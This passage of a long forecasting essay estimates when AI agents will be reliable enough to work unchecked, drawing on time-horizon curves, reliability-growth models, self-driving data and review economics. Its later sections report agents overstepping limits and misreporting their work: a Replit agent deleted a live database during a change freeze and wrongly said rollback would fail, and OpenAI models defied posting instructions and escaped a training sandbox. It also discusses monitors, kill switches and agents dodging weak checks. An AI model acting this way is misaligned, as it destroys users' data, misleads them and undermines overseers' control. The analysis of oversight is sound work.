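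Checking the work within each run also showed that, for at least some chains, errors accumulated faster in the second half. This result doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption, so the hazard did rise on this task. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rate returned to the level of a short task. This supports splitting long jobs if someone can verify the intermediate results.

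The experiments tested two small models on arithmetic, which is very different from a frontier agent repairing software. They show that the assumption can fail, but they don't establish that it fails in METR's data. If it does fail there in the same direction, Zhao's method overstates how much hazards rise.

### The missing data

Measuring how the hazard changes within a task requires different data from measuring the 99% horizon. For the hazard, Zhao recommends that evaluators record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance, and build tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps. Running some tasks at two lengths would directly test whether making a task longer makes its opening steps harder. An evaluator that already repeats its runs could do this with little extra effort.

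Measuring the 99% horizon requires many more short tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 99% will complete 299 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time. So an evaluator would need roughly 300 tasks of about the same length, with no failures, to be reasonably confident that the rate is at least 99%. METR's suite had 228 tasks in total, ranging in length from seconds to 30 hours. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much, because the agent usually gets the same result. Telling the curves apart where failure rates are about 0.01% would be harder still, and Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

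METR publishes no 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many short tasks. Such tasks are also harder to design and time, and the results would be very sensitive to the method and to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent scores 99%. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% ones, but this is an extrapolation. The tasks it added in November are mostly long ones, which take people far more time than the old tasks.

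### How the curve changes the date

Extrapolating the agents' own record put eight-hour tasks at 80% success on real work in summer 2028, or in late 2029 with slower doubling. Adding a tenfold margin for higher reliability moved those dates to late 2029 and late 2031. With the values of *b* and *k* used above, the three curves imply that going from 80% to 99% takes more than a tenfold margin:

| Curve | 80% horizon ÷ 99% horizon | 99% at eight hours, doubling every 131 days | 99% at eight hours, doubling every 7 months |
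|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 22 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Log-logistic | 55 | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2033 |
| Weibull | 175 | Spring 2031 | Early 2034 |

The choice of curve moves the date by about one year if doubling is fast and almost two if it is slow. The doubling time moves it more, by two to three years.

These dates apply curves from METR's tasks to real work, where success may fall off differently. If Naam is right about OpenAI, its agents' 80% horizon on real work is about fifteen times shorter than their 50% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. Extending that flatter curve to 99% gives an absurd horizon of about a second. The wider gap more likely arises because some real requests are impossible, as Naam's critics suggested. If so, there may be no 99% horizon on unfiltered work.

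But a firm can reserve for people the jobs on which an agent consistently fails. The table is therefore too pessimistic for jobs that recur in much the same form, and agents could start doing those unsupervised years before they reach 99% on all jobs of the same length. For one-off jobs, the firm has no earlier results to sort by, so the later dates are the better guide.

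## How fast rare failures are removed

The dates for 99% success assume that agents keep improving at the same pace once they succeed most of the time. Improvement could slow, because developers find the common failures quickly and are left with rare ones, which take far more use to discover. A forecaster has to decide whether going from 99% to 99.9% takes less work than going from 90% to 99%, about as much, or much more.

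### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy thinks that each nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes the same amount of work. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that a demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months, and that more remained. Around 2014, an early Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto, about six years before the public could pay for a driverless ride.

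He expects a long wait wherever failure can do serious harm. Unlike Christiano, he counts software that customers depend on among these cases, since one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He exempts much "vibe coding", in which people let AI write casual programs for them.

Karpathy answered talk of a "year of agents" by calling this "the decade of agents", which implies that an agent will be able to do the work of an employee or intern by about 2035. He based this on the abilities that agents lacked, such as remembering what a user had taught them and operating a computer well, rather than on counting nines of reliability. He thought the problems were hard but solvable, and after 15 years in the field a decade felt right to him.

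METR's time horizons also imply that each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of time. On Ord's constant-hazard curve, a reliable agent's failure rate on tasks of a fixed length is roughly inversely proportional to its horizon, so a tenfold longer horizon cuts failures by about a factor of ten, which adds one nine. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, which take 14 months at 131 days each. The log-logistic and Weibull curves used earlier give 18 and 24 months. Karpathy's pace at Tesla overlaps with the slower of these estimates.

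### The Duane model

Reliability engineers often describe improvement by how much experience it takes. According to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, the Duane model has been very successful at describing how industrial products improve during testing. If *t* is the total experience so far, in hours, miles or tasks, then

cumulative failures = *a* × *t*^*b*, and failure rate = *a* × *b* × *t*^(*b* − 1).

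The number *a* sets the scale, and *b* is between 0 and 1 when the product is improving. This *b* is unrelated to the *b* in METR's curve. To cut the failure rate tenfold, total experience must grow by a factor of 10^(1/(1 − *b*)).

| *b* | Growth in total experience needed for one more nine |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 times |
| 0.4 | 46 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 2,150 times |

NIST's typical range corresponds to *b* between 0.4 and 0.7, so the top row is better than most products achieve. In the handbook's worked example, a system fails ten times in 1,500 hours of testing and by the end averages about 310 hours between failures, which gives a fitted *b* of 0.48. Cutting the failure rate tenfold from there would bring the total testing time to about 129,000 hours, which is 15 years for one machine but less than two months for a hundred machines running in parallel.

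This doesn't contradict Karpathy, because experience can grow exponentially. If customers give agents ten times as much work each year, each additional nine of reliability takes two years when *b* is 0.5 and 17 months when it is 0.3. Each nine would take longer if growth in use slowed.

Improvement could also stop. NIST's *NHPP power law* notes that the model assumes continual fixes and that the failure rate stays constant once they end. Jones's NASA conference paper *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* (2022) argues that growth usually levels off at a constant failure rate set by rare or uncorrectable failures. The impossible requests that Naam's critics described could set such a limit for agents, though agents could still learn to recognise those requests and hand them back.

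### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that companies can make their cars acceptably safe by driving them and fixing failures as they occur. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compared two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Both drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix every kind of surprise that turns up.

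| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Result of a billion test miles | Each kind appears about 10 times | About 1% of kinds appear |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

The two cars have the same failure rate before testing, so that rate can't be used to predict which one will improve. Engineers call the second pattern a heavy tail because rare events together cause most of the failures.

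If developers fix each kind of failure when it first appears, *b* in the Duane model measures how heavy the tail of rare failures is. When *b* is 0.5, failures that are ten times rarer come in about three times as many kinds, so together they do about a third as much damage. As *b* approaches 1, they come in close to ten times as many kinds and together do almost as much damage as the common ones, so fixing the common ones hardly helps.

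Koopman's example assumes that each fix removes only one kind of failure. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds belong to 1,000 families, and that fixing one member fixes its whole family. About 63% of families would appear during the billion miles, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. With 100 families, the second car would do as well as the first. Training a better model can remove many related failures at once, which is the best reason to expect agents to improve faster than a heavy tail suggests.

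Recent experience with self-driving cars is less encouraging. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Many hard cases are new combinations of familiar things. For example, a car should respond differently to a road worker holding a portable stop sign than to a person resting a hand on the post of a fixed one. Koopman thinks that catching enough of these cases is "easily a decade away", if companies can do it at all. In the meantime, remote staff handle the cases that the car recognises as difficult, but machine learning tends to be overconfident in difficult cases, so the car may not recognise them.

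A similar dispute about software appears in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* and the discussion below it. The essay argues that the real world has so many unusual combinations that patching them one at a time will never bring failures close to zero. A reader replied that the largest technology companies ship software full of bugs, fix problems as they come up, and still make a great deal of money. Both sides agreed that such software doesn't need to be highly reliable. A heavy tail therefore delays agents mainly in work where a rare failure has serious consequences.

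### Proving a low failure rate

Developers need a great deal of evidence to show that they have removed rare failures. If an agent fails each independent task with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So *n* tasks without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. However easy it is to achieve, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as much testing to prove.

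In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car is at least as safe would take

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275,000,000 miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars did cause deaths at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are much more common, and a few million miles would be enough to test for them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety from fatal crashes by test-driving before release. Waymo indeed opened to the public first, and its safety comparison had reached only 271 million miles by June 2026.

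Other evidence can raise or lower the required mileage. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) calculated that a car would need only 69 million miles without a death if engineers were 90% confident, before any road test, that it was a hundred times safer than a human driver. If they were 10% confident, it would need 476 million, because the method makes cautious assumptions about whatever the engineers don't know.

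To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers need to see it complete 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 47,000 tasks in total. Even an agent twice as reliable as required would complete all 30,000 tasks without a failure only 22% of the time.

Checking the results can take far longer than running the tasks. If each task takes an hour, a thousand copies of the agent can finish all 30,000 in 30 hours, compared with the 12.5 years RAND estimated for cars. But if an expert needs an hour to check each result, checking takes 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. The tasks must also be varied and resemble what customers will ask for. When the vendor changes the model, the old results are only weak evidence about the new one.

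### California's disengagement reports

The longest public record of an AI system losing its rare failures comes from California, which has required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements since 2014. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. Waymo's distance between disengagements grew as follows:

| Year | Miles per disengagement |
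|---|---|
| 2015 | About 1,250 |
| 2016 | About 5,000 |
| 2017 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 13,219 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

The figures up to 2019 come from Automotive Fleet (2017), Waymo (2019) and Claims Journal (2020), and the last comes from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*, an advocacy group's summary of state data. Waymo gained one nine between 2015 and 2019. General Motors improved much faster, from about 18 disengagements per thousand miles in 2016 to 0.8 a year later, according to Claims Journal (2018). Its subsidiary Cruise reached one per 12,221 miles in 2019, a 220-fold improvement since 2016, or 2.3 nines in three years. Cruise started with a much higher disengagement rate than Waymo, and common failures are quicker to remove.

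Waymo's rate improved by less than half over the next six years, even though the company removed the drivers from its taxis during that time. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the reports leave out cars in commercial service. As the easy driving moved into commercial service, the remaining tests probably included more new vehicles and unfamiliar places, so Waymo's system almost certainly improved more than the table shows.

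The reports have other flaws:

- Most disengagements are minor or precautionary. One study found about one accident per 178 disengagements, according to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).
- Companies follow different reporting practices and change their technology within a year, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out.
- Some samples are tiny. The Chinese start-up AutoX had the best record for 2021 with one disengagement in 50,100 miles, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles. With so little data, its true rate could plausibly have been one per 11,000 miles.
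- A company can improve its figure by telling drivers to intervene less, which may make the tests more dangerous.

California has now dropped disengagement reporting, which "did not provide meaningful safety insights" according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). Since 28 April companies have had to report more specific events, such as hard braking and cars that get stuck, under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Counts of how often people interrupt an AI agent deserve similar caution, because users may stop watching easy tasks and interrupt only on hard ones.

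Zhao, Robu and colleagues used the old reports to test the Duane model and seven rivals. They fitted the models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months and used each one to predict the distance to the next disengagement. Most predictions were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, though correcting for past errors removed much of the bias. The best-calibrated model before correction was Musa-Okumoto, in which each extra nine of reliability eventually takes only ten times as much experience. The team warned against relying on any such model for safety, because one software update can break the trend and the forecast won't change until the next failure.

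### The Princeton reliability study

For agents themselves, the broadest evidence is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a Princeton team that includes Narayanan and Kapoor. It treats reliability as separate from average success and divides it into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs give the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
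- Robustness: whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks, which required web browsing and work with files, and each of 26 airline customer service tasks. The team left out another 24 airline tasks because they contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

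Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Agents often failed to repeat a success, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when the team reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Stated confidence became noticeably more accurate on average, but on the assistant tasks, some of the newest models' confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Recent models clearly improved on safety, breaking far fewer rules, but the overall figure leaves this out because the team scored safety separately. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

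These results don't measure how fast agents gain nines of reliability. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, so an agent can succeed much more often and still score lower on consistency. The test is also too small to detect rare failures. By the rule of three, an agent that succeeded on all 165 tasks could still have a failure rate of up to about 2%.

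The study is more informative about whether firms can work around the failures that remain. To do that, firms need agents that either fail on the same jobs every time or signal when they are likely to be wrong. The study suggests that agents up to mid-2026 were improving slowly at both. It didn't test later models such as Claude Fable 5.2, whose large gain on freelance projects was in average success, which doesn't measure either of these.

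### Why agents could be faster or slower than cars

Agents can gather experience far more quickly than cars. If a million customers each gave an agent ten jobs a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million jobs would appear about once a day. Waymo gives about 51,000 rides a day in California, so a failure that occurs once in ten million rides would appear about every six months. An agent's developer can also rerun a failed job thousands of times on a copy of the customer's files and send the fix to every user overnight. Karpathy agreed that anything purely digital is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world.

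Patel also argued in the interview that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which agents now get from the language models they run on. Moving an agent into a new occupation might then resemble moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this language models really provide, since they still make many mistakes.

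But developers can learn only from failures that somebody notices. A car crash is obvious, while a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unseen for months, so developers could learn less from a billion agent jobs than from a billion miles of driving. Simulations can also miss failures because they test only the situations that their designers thought of, as Koopman pointed out for cars.

New versions can also bring new failures. Nuro, another self-driving company, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Measured reliability therefore doesn't always rise, though the drop could be due to harder tests rather than worse software. Agent developers replace the whole model every few months, so a firm that has spent a year learning where one model fails may have to do the same for the next.

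General-purpose agents also have a wider range of work than self-driving cars. Karpathy described driving as one task among thousands, and thought that software engineering alone had more ways to go wrong.

Attackers may be the greatest difference. In all the models above, rare situations turn up by chance, but someone who finds an instruction that makes an agent leak data can use it every day, against every customer with the same model. A weakness that ordinary users would hit once in ten million jobs then stops being rare. Robotaxis have had only mild trouble from attackers, such as people putting traffic cones on them, and Karpathy wondered what the equivalent would be for agents. The Princeton team did not test attacks.

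For agents doing office work that people can check easily, failure rates will probably fall faster than they did for self-driving cars. This is much less likely for agents that read messages from strangers or do work whose errors stay hidden.

### What each pace implies

The table extends the earlier dates for eight-hour tasks on real work by two nines, from 99% success to 99.99%, or one failure in 10,000 tasks. The ranges for time horizons come from the three curves. The last row applies Karpathy's pace at Tesla, starting from 80% success in summer 2028, which is 1.3 nines short of 99%.

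| Pace | Time per nine | 99% success | 99.99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons double every 131 days | 14–24 months | Spring 2030 to spring 2031 | Autumn 2032 to spring 2035 |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 23–39 months | Mid-2032 to early 2034 | 2036 to 2040 |
| Two or three nines in five years | 20–30 months | Autumn 2030 to autumn 2031 | Early 2034 to late 2036 |

Requiring a failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks instead of one in 100 therefore adds between two and a half and six and a half years. Every row assumes that the failure rate falls steadily. If failures have a heavy tail, or if impossible requests put a floor under the failure rate, the target in the last column would be reached later or not at all.

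## How reliable an agent must be before it is left alone

Requiring 99.99% success instead of 99% adds years to the forecast, so a forecaster has to know how reliable customers need the agent to be for each job. A programmer may accept a one-in-ten chance that a code change is wrong if undoing it takes a minute, but nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Whether customers stop checking the agent's work depends on how often it fails, how much harm a failure does, and how much effort a check takes.

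### When a check stops paying

Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails a job, *q* the share of failures that a check catches, *L* the loss from a failure that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking a job prevents an average loss of *p* × *q* × *L*, so it stops paying when

*p* × *q* × *L* < *c*.

Suppose that an agent fails 1% of jobs, a reviewer catches 80% of the failures, and each review costs $50. If an uncaught failure costs $10,000, a review is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $80, and the firm should keep reviewing. If an uncaught failure costs $1,000, a review is worth only $8, and the firm should stop. (Someone has to redo failed work even when a check catches it, so *L* should include only the extra cost of finding out too late.)

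Rearranging the formula gives the threshold failure rate, *c* ÷ (*q* × *L*). The next table calculates it for four jobs, using invented inputs whose relative sizes are plausible.

| Job | Check | *c* | *q* | *L* | Checking stops paying below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change that has passed its tests | A programmer reads it | $50 | 0.8 | $500 | 1 failure in 8 |
| Legal filing | A lawyer spends two hours on it | $600 | 0.9 | $100,000 | 1 in 150 |
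| Bank transfer to a new supplier | A colleague confirms the account number | $5 | 0.9 | $20,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Ten-mile car journey | A safety driver sits at the wheel | $10 | 0.5 | $10 million | 1 in 500,000 |

The bank transfer has a stricter bar than the legal filing, even though less money is at stake, because checking it costs so little. Its bar is about 2.7 nines higher than the code change's. If each nine takes 14 to 24 months, as the faster trend in time horizons implies, an agent that failed equally often at both jobs could be left alone with transfers three to five years after it could be left alone with code. The gap Christiano describes between driving and engineering is of the same kind, but larger.

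The rule fails in the last row. One fatal crash in 500,000 ten-mile journeys is one per 5 million miles, about 20 times the average American rate, and no regulator would accept that. The formula compares the operator's savings on wages with a risk that falls mostly on passengers and pedestrians.

### Using agents before trusting them

Firms can profit from an agent long before they stop checking it. Suppose a person does a job in eight hours for $800, and reviewing an agent's attempt takes a fifth of that time and so costs $160. If the agent succeeds with probability *s* and the firm reruns it until the reviewer accepts the result, each usable result needs 1/*s* reviews on average and costs $160 ÷ *s* in human time. That is less than $800 if the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time, ignoring computing costs and assuming that the reviewer catches every error and the attempts are independent.

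The same review stops paying much later. With *q* at a more realistic 0.8 and *L* at $10,000, the failure rate must fall below

$160 ÷ (0.8 × $10,000) = 2%.

Between roughly 20% and 98% success, then, the firm gains from using the agent but still pays a person to check all its work. Rapid growth in the use of agents is therefore weak evidence that anyone trusts them. Cheaper computing doesn't change the 98% figure, because the formula for it includes only the reviewer's time and the loss.

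A firm also has to measure its agent's failure rate. By the rule of three, it would need about 10,800 transfers without an error to show that the agent gets fewer than one in 3,600 wrong. At 50 transfers a week, that would take about four years. Vendors could shorten this by pooling their customers' records, but an older model's records are weaker evidence about a new model. Cautious customers will probably keep checking their agents' work for some time after the agents are reliable enough.

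### Making failures cheaper

A firm can also reach the bar without a better agent, by reducing what a failure costs. If backups let the firm in the first example undo nine failures in ten for $200 each, the average loss falls from $10,000 to

0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,180,

and a $50 review is worth only about $9. The backups have done nearly as much as an extra nine of reliability.

Ways to undo an agent's mistakes help only if they work and the user knows about them. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data himself, so the loss was much smaller than he first believed. Replit explained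 in its introductory documentation that a rollback also reversed database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The first change is a kind of sandbox, an enclosed environment where an agent can make mistakes without affecting anything outside. A few days after the Replit incident, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was experimenting with it. The blogger Jack Vanlightly discusses this case alongside Lemkin's. If the agent had been working on copies of the files in a sandbox, the failure would have done almost no harm.

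Spending limits also reduce *L*, but a limit on each payment doesn't cap the total. An agent that may spend up to $500 at a time can lose $50,000 in a hundred payments. Knight Capital lost its money through millions of small trades, which is why trading firms now have kill switches. If a firm also sets a daily limit of $5,000, that is the most it can lose before someone checks the account the next morning.

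### Agents that know when to ask

An agent can lower the failure rate of the work it does alone by handing back the jobs it is unsure about. Suppose the agent with a 1% failure rate flags 40 jobs in every 1,000, and these include eight of its ten failures. Checking a flagged job is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $1,600. The other 960 jobs contain two failures, so checking one of them is worth about $17. That is well below the $50 a check costs, so the firm reviews only the 40 flagged jobs instead of all 1,000.

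This works only if the agent is less sure of the jobs it gets wrong than of the jobs it gets right. On general assistant tasks, some of the newest models in the Princeton study were worse at telling the two apart than earlier models.

Automatic tests reduce the effort of checking an agent's work. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that people should decide how much freedom to give an agent by asking what verification would justify it. At the level he considers typical of software engineering, an agent takes on a bounded task and supplies evidence that it has finished, such as passing tests, screenshots or steps that reproduce a bug. At the next level, it works towards a goal until it meets a condition that a program can measure, so "load this page in under a second" is a suitable goal but "improve the user experience" is not.

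People should keep using cheap checks for longer than expensive ones. A test that costs ten cents is worth running until the expected loss it prevents falls below ten cents, so firms may never stop running automatic checks. They will drop the human check instead, once the automatic checks have removed enough of the failures that a person would have caught.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

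Many firms will want a second AI system to do the checking. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose again that an agent fails 1% of jobs, and that a checker misses one failure in ten. If those misses are unrelated to what caused the failure, 0.1% of jobs end in an uncaught failure, and adding a person's review is worth only $8.

Now suppose that six in ten of the agent's failures come from misreading the request in a way that the checker shares. The checker misses all of these and a tenth of the rest, so the rate of uncaught failures is

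1% × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.64%.

The human review is then worth $51, just enough to justify its cost. Adding more copies of the checker barely helps, because the rate cannot fall below 0.6%. Tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness, since a misunderstanding of the request can affect both the code and the tests. A checker from a different developer, or a test written before the agent started, is more likely to catch such errors.

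*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams can also check less than one agent working alone. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

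The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A customer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from the same team's results on another task.

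Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the assembled program on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. The gap averaged 24 points across the models and shrank to 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

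Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. The lead ran on the same model as the other agents, so a copy of that model could correct these failures when it had the duty and authority to do so. The failures were therefore not simply blind spots that every copy shared.

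The study is a limited guide to checking because it measured how agents traded safety against cost, not how often they made plain errors, and it covered only Anthropic's models. Another Claude model also judged from the transcripts who had tested what. But the study shows that a firm can't estimate *q* by counting reviewers.

### Whether people stop checking too early

For human reviewers, *q* falls when failures become rare or, as Osmani notes, when requests for approval all start to feel the same. If a bored reviewer catches only 20% of failures instead of 80%, the review worth $80 in the first example is worth only $20 but still costs $50. The firm would save money by dropping the review, but it would do better to make the reviewer more attentive, for example by sending fewer jobs for review.

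The clearest evidence that some people stop checking too early comes from lawyers. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Looking up a citation takes minutes, and the chatbots of the time often made citations up, so checking was clearly worth the time. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings, so fines and embarrassing headlines were not enough to stop the mistake. We can't tell from these cases how common it is, because they came to light when opponents and judges looked up the citations, and nobody knows how many lawyers did check.

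The evidence from programming is less clear. Experienced Claude Code users manually approve fewer actions but interrupt more often, so they may have moved their attention to where it matters. Finding out whether they check too little would require comparing how much they review with the errors they miss, and Anthropic's usage data don't include those errors.

### Large losses and who pays for them

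A firm can apply the formula correctly and still undervalue review if it hasn't yet seen the agent's most expensive kind of failure. Suppose that most of an agent's failures cost $500 but one in 500 costs $5 million. The true average loss is about $10,500, and a review is worth $84. After 100 failures, there is an 82% chance that the firm has not seen a $5 million one. It would then estimate the average loss at $500, value a review at $4 and stop checking. The average can also mislead a firm that knows the odds, since a small company may not survive a $5 million loss.

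The firm that decides whether to check an agent's work may also bear only part of the loss from a mistake. If customers or the public bear nine-tenths of it, a review that prevents $80 of harm saves the firm only $8, and the firm has no financial reason to do the review if it costs more than that. Liability law can correct this by making the firm pay for the harm. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If other courts agree, companies that use agents will have to pay for their agents' mistakes unless they can recover the money from the vendor.

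Insurance normally turns a rare, ruinous loss into a steady expense. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A firm whose policy contains such a clause has to buy separate cover or carry the risk itself. Insurers have a particular reason for caution because thousands of customers may run the same model, and one flaw could lead them all to claim in the same week.

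Some professions require a check no matter how reliable the work is. Whoever signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. That duty would remain even if an agent made only one error in a million filings, so when agents can file without supervision depends on when courts change their rules as well as on the technology.

### Misbehaviour that is not random

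The formula assumes that failures are accidents, equally likely whether or not anyone is looking. This assumption fails for agents that deliberately work around restrictions. Their failures may be concentrated where the checks are weakest, so a *q* measured on ordinary mistakes will be too high.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but it published them on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions called for. In other cases, each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence did not. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt it. When the company replayed a small set of the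 earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor.

A check on an agent must both detect a problem and stop the agent in time. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until the start of October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would have removed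 most of the delay, though not the 18 minutes before a person responded.

Such incidents can postpone deployment even as agents become more capable. In late September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Training agents to be more persistent could reduce ordinary failures on long tasks but increase deliberate failures.

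In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, concluded that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, much like employees with access to important systems (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). A model need not be malicious to pose this risk, since any capable insider can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. He therefore wants companies to keep the controls outside the model, log its actions in records that nobody can alter, never let a model check its own work, and make sure that an authorised person can stop it mid-task.

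Microsoft sells security software, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice, but it deals with a problem that the formula cannot, which is that nobody has a good estimate of how often a model will deliberately misbehave. A firm can still work out the most damage an agent's permissions allow and decide whether it could bear that loss. Companies already trust employees this way, without reading every email they send. Nadella's approach therefore allows a lot of unsupervised work if the permissions are narrow, but it helps less with jobs that require broad access, such as running a company's whole computer system.

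### Signs that agents have met the bar

A fall in the number of steps that people approve would be a poor sign, because a vendor can cause it by changing a default setting. A few months without a publicised incident would not prove much either, since many errors stay hidden. Better evidence would include:

- Insurers cover unreviewed agent work at a low price. A premium of $2 per job for $10,000 of cover would imply that the insurer expects fewer than one total loss in 5,000 jobs.
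- Firms check a random sample of finished work and publish error rates below *c* ÷ (*q* × *L*) for that kind of job.
- Firms pay for fewer hours of review while their agents do more work, and refunds, rollbacks and legal claims don't rise.
- Courts and professional bodies let people rely on an agent's work without personally checking it.

Assessing the risk of deliberate misbehaviour requires a different kind of evidence, because a model that behaves well in a sample may not do so elsewhere. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, treats them as a long-term aim and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

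Customers' reactions to the next serious incident will also help show whether they have accepted unsupervised work. They probably have if they tighten one limit and leave their agents running, as stock exchanges and trading firms did after Knight's loss. If they go back to approving every step, they had stopped checking before they were ready to bear the losses.

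## Combining reference classes into one forecast

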